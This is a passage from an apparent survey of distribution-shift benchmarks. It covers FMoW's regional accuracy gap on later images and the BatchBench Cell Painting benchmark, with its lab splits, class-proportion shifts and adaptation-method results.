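In FMoW, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Koh and colleagues found no real difference in accuracy between regions on images from the training period, but on the later images a model scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. A developer who checked for regional differences on held-out images from the training years would have missed this gap before releasing the model.

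FMoW still gives only one score for everything after its cut-off date. Anyone running a satellite service for ten years needs to know how fast accuracy falls and how often to collect new labels. The large gain from true labels on FMoW suggests that occasional relabelling would help much more than the adaptation methods tested so far, but working out how often to relabel would require yearly scores.

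### BatchBench

*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) combines new domains with changed class proportions. Its images come from Cell Painting, a technique that stains parts of a cell so that changes in its appearance are visible under a microscope. The model must identify which of 2,000 candidate compounds the cells received, using a single image.

The data come from 13 laboratories with different microscopes and procedures. Eight are used for training, one for validation and four for a test set that the organisers never release. Entrants submit code, which the organisers run on the test images. The code may adapt to the unlabelled test images before making predictions, so the evaluation is transductive. The rules also ban models whose pretraining included images from the test laboratories, which addresses the overlap problem that arises when CLIP is tested on DomainNet.

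The class proportions change as well. Eight positive controls, compounds with strong and well-known effects, make up 51% of the public images and 36% of the test images. The share from a reference library of 293 compounds rises from 25% to 55%, and the share from the remaining compounds, which have about 12 public images each, falls from 24% to 9%.

| Method | Overall | Positive controls | Reference library | Remaining compounds |
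|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.5% | 46.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DANN | 17.0% | 46.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| CORAL | 20.1% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| AdaBN | 24.4% | 64.6% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| TENT | 24.9% | 66.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| ARM-BN | 26.0% | 66.5% | 3.5% | 0.4% |

The last three methods adjust the network to each plate of test samples. AdaBN recomputes the means and variances that the network uses to normalize its features. TENT also changes a few weights to make predictions more confident, and ARM-BN trains the network with this kind of adjustment. AdaBN's recalculation gives most of the gain, while DANN again gives none.

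The overall score mostly measures how well a model recognizes eight compounds. Positive controls account for more than 90% of ARM-BN's correct answers. The change in proportions also has a large effect by itself. If the images were mixed in the public proportions and accuracy on each subset stayed the same, the unadapted model would score about 24% instead of 17.5%, a difference almost as large as AdaBN's gain.

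Topf and colleagues give the chance level as 0.05%, but the classes are so unequal that always naming one typical positive control would score 4.5%. They also tested Claude Opus 5.5 without training it on the task, showing it each image with the chemical structures of all the candidates. It got 41 of 46,150 images right, compared with about 23 for random guessing and about 87 for always naming one typical compound from the reference library.

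The reported results don't include accuracy on new images from the training laboratories, so they don't show whether models fail on the reference library because the laboratories are new or because the compounds hardly change the cells. The organisers could find out by moving a few labelled plates from the test laboratories into training, as Koh and colleagues did with a single slide.
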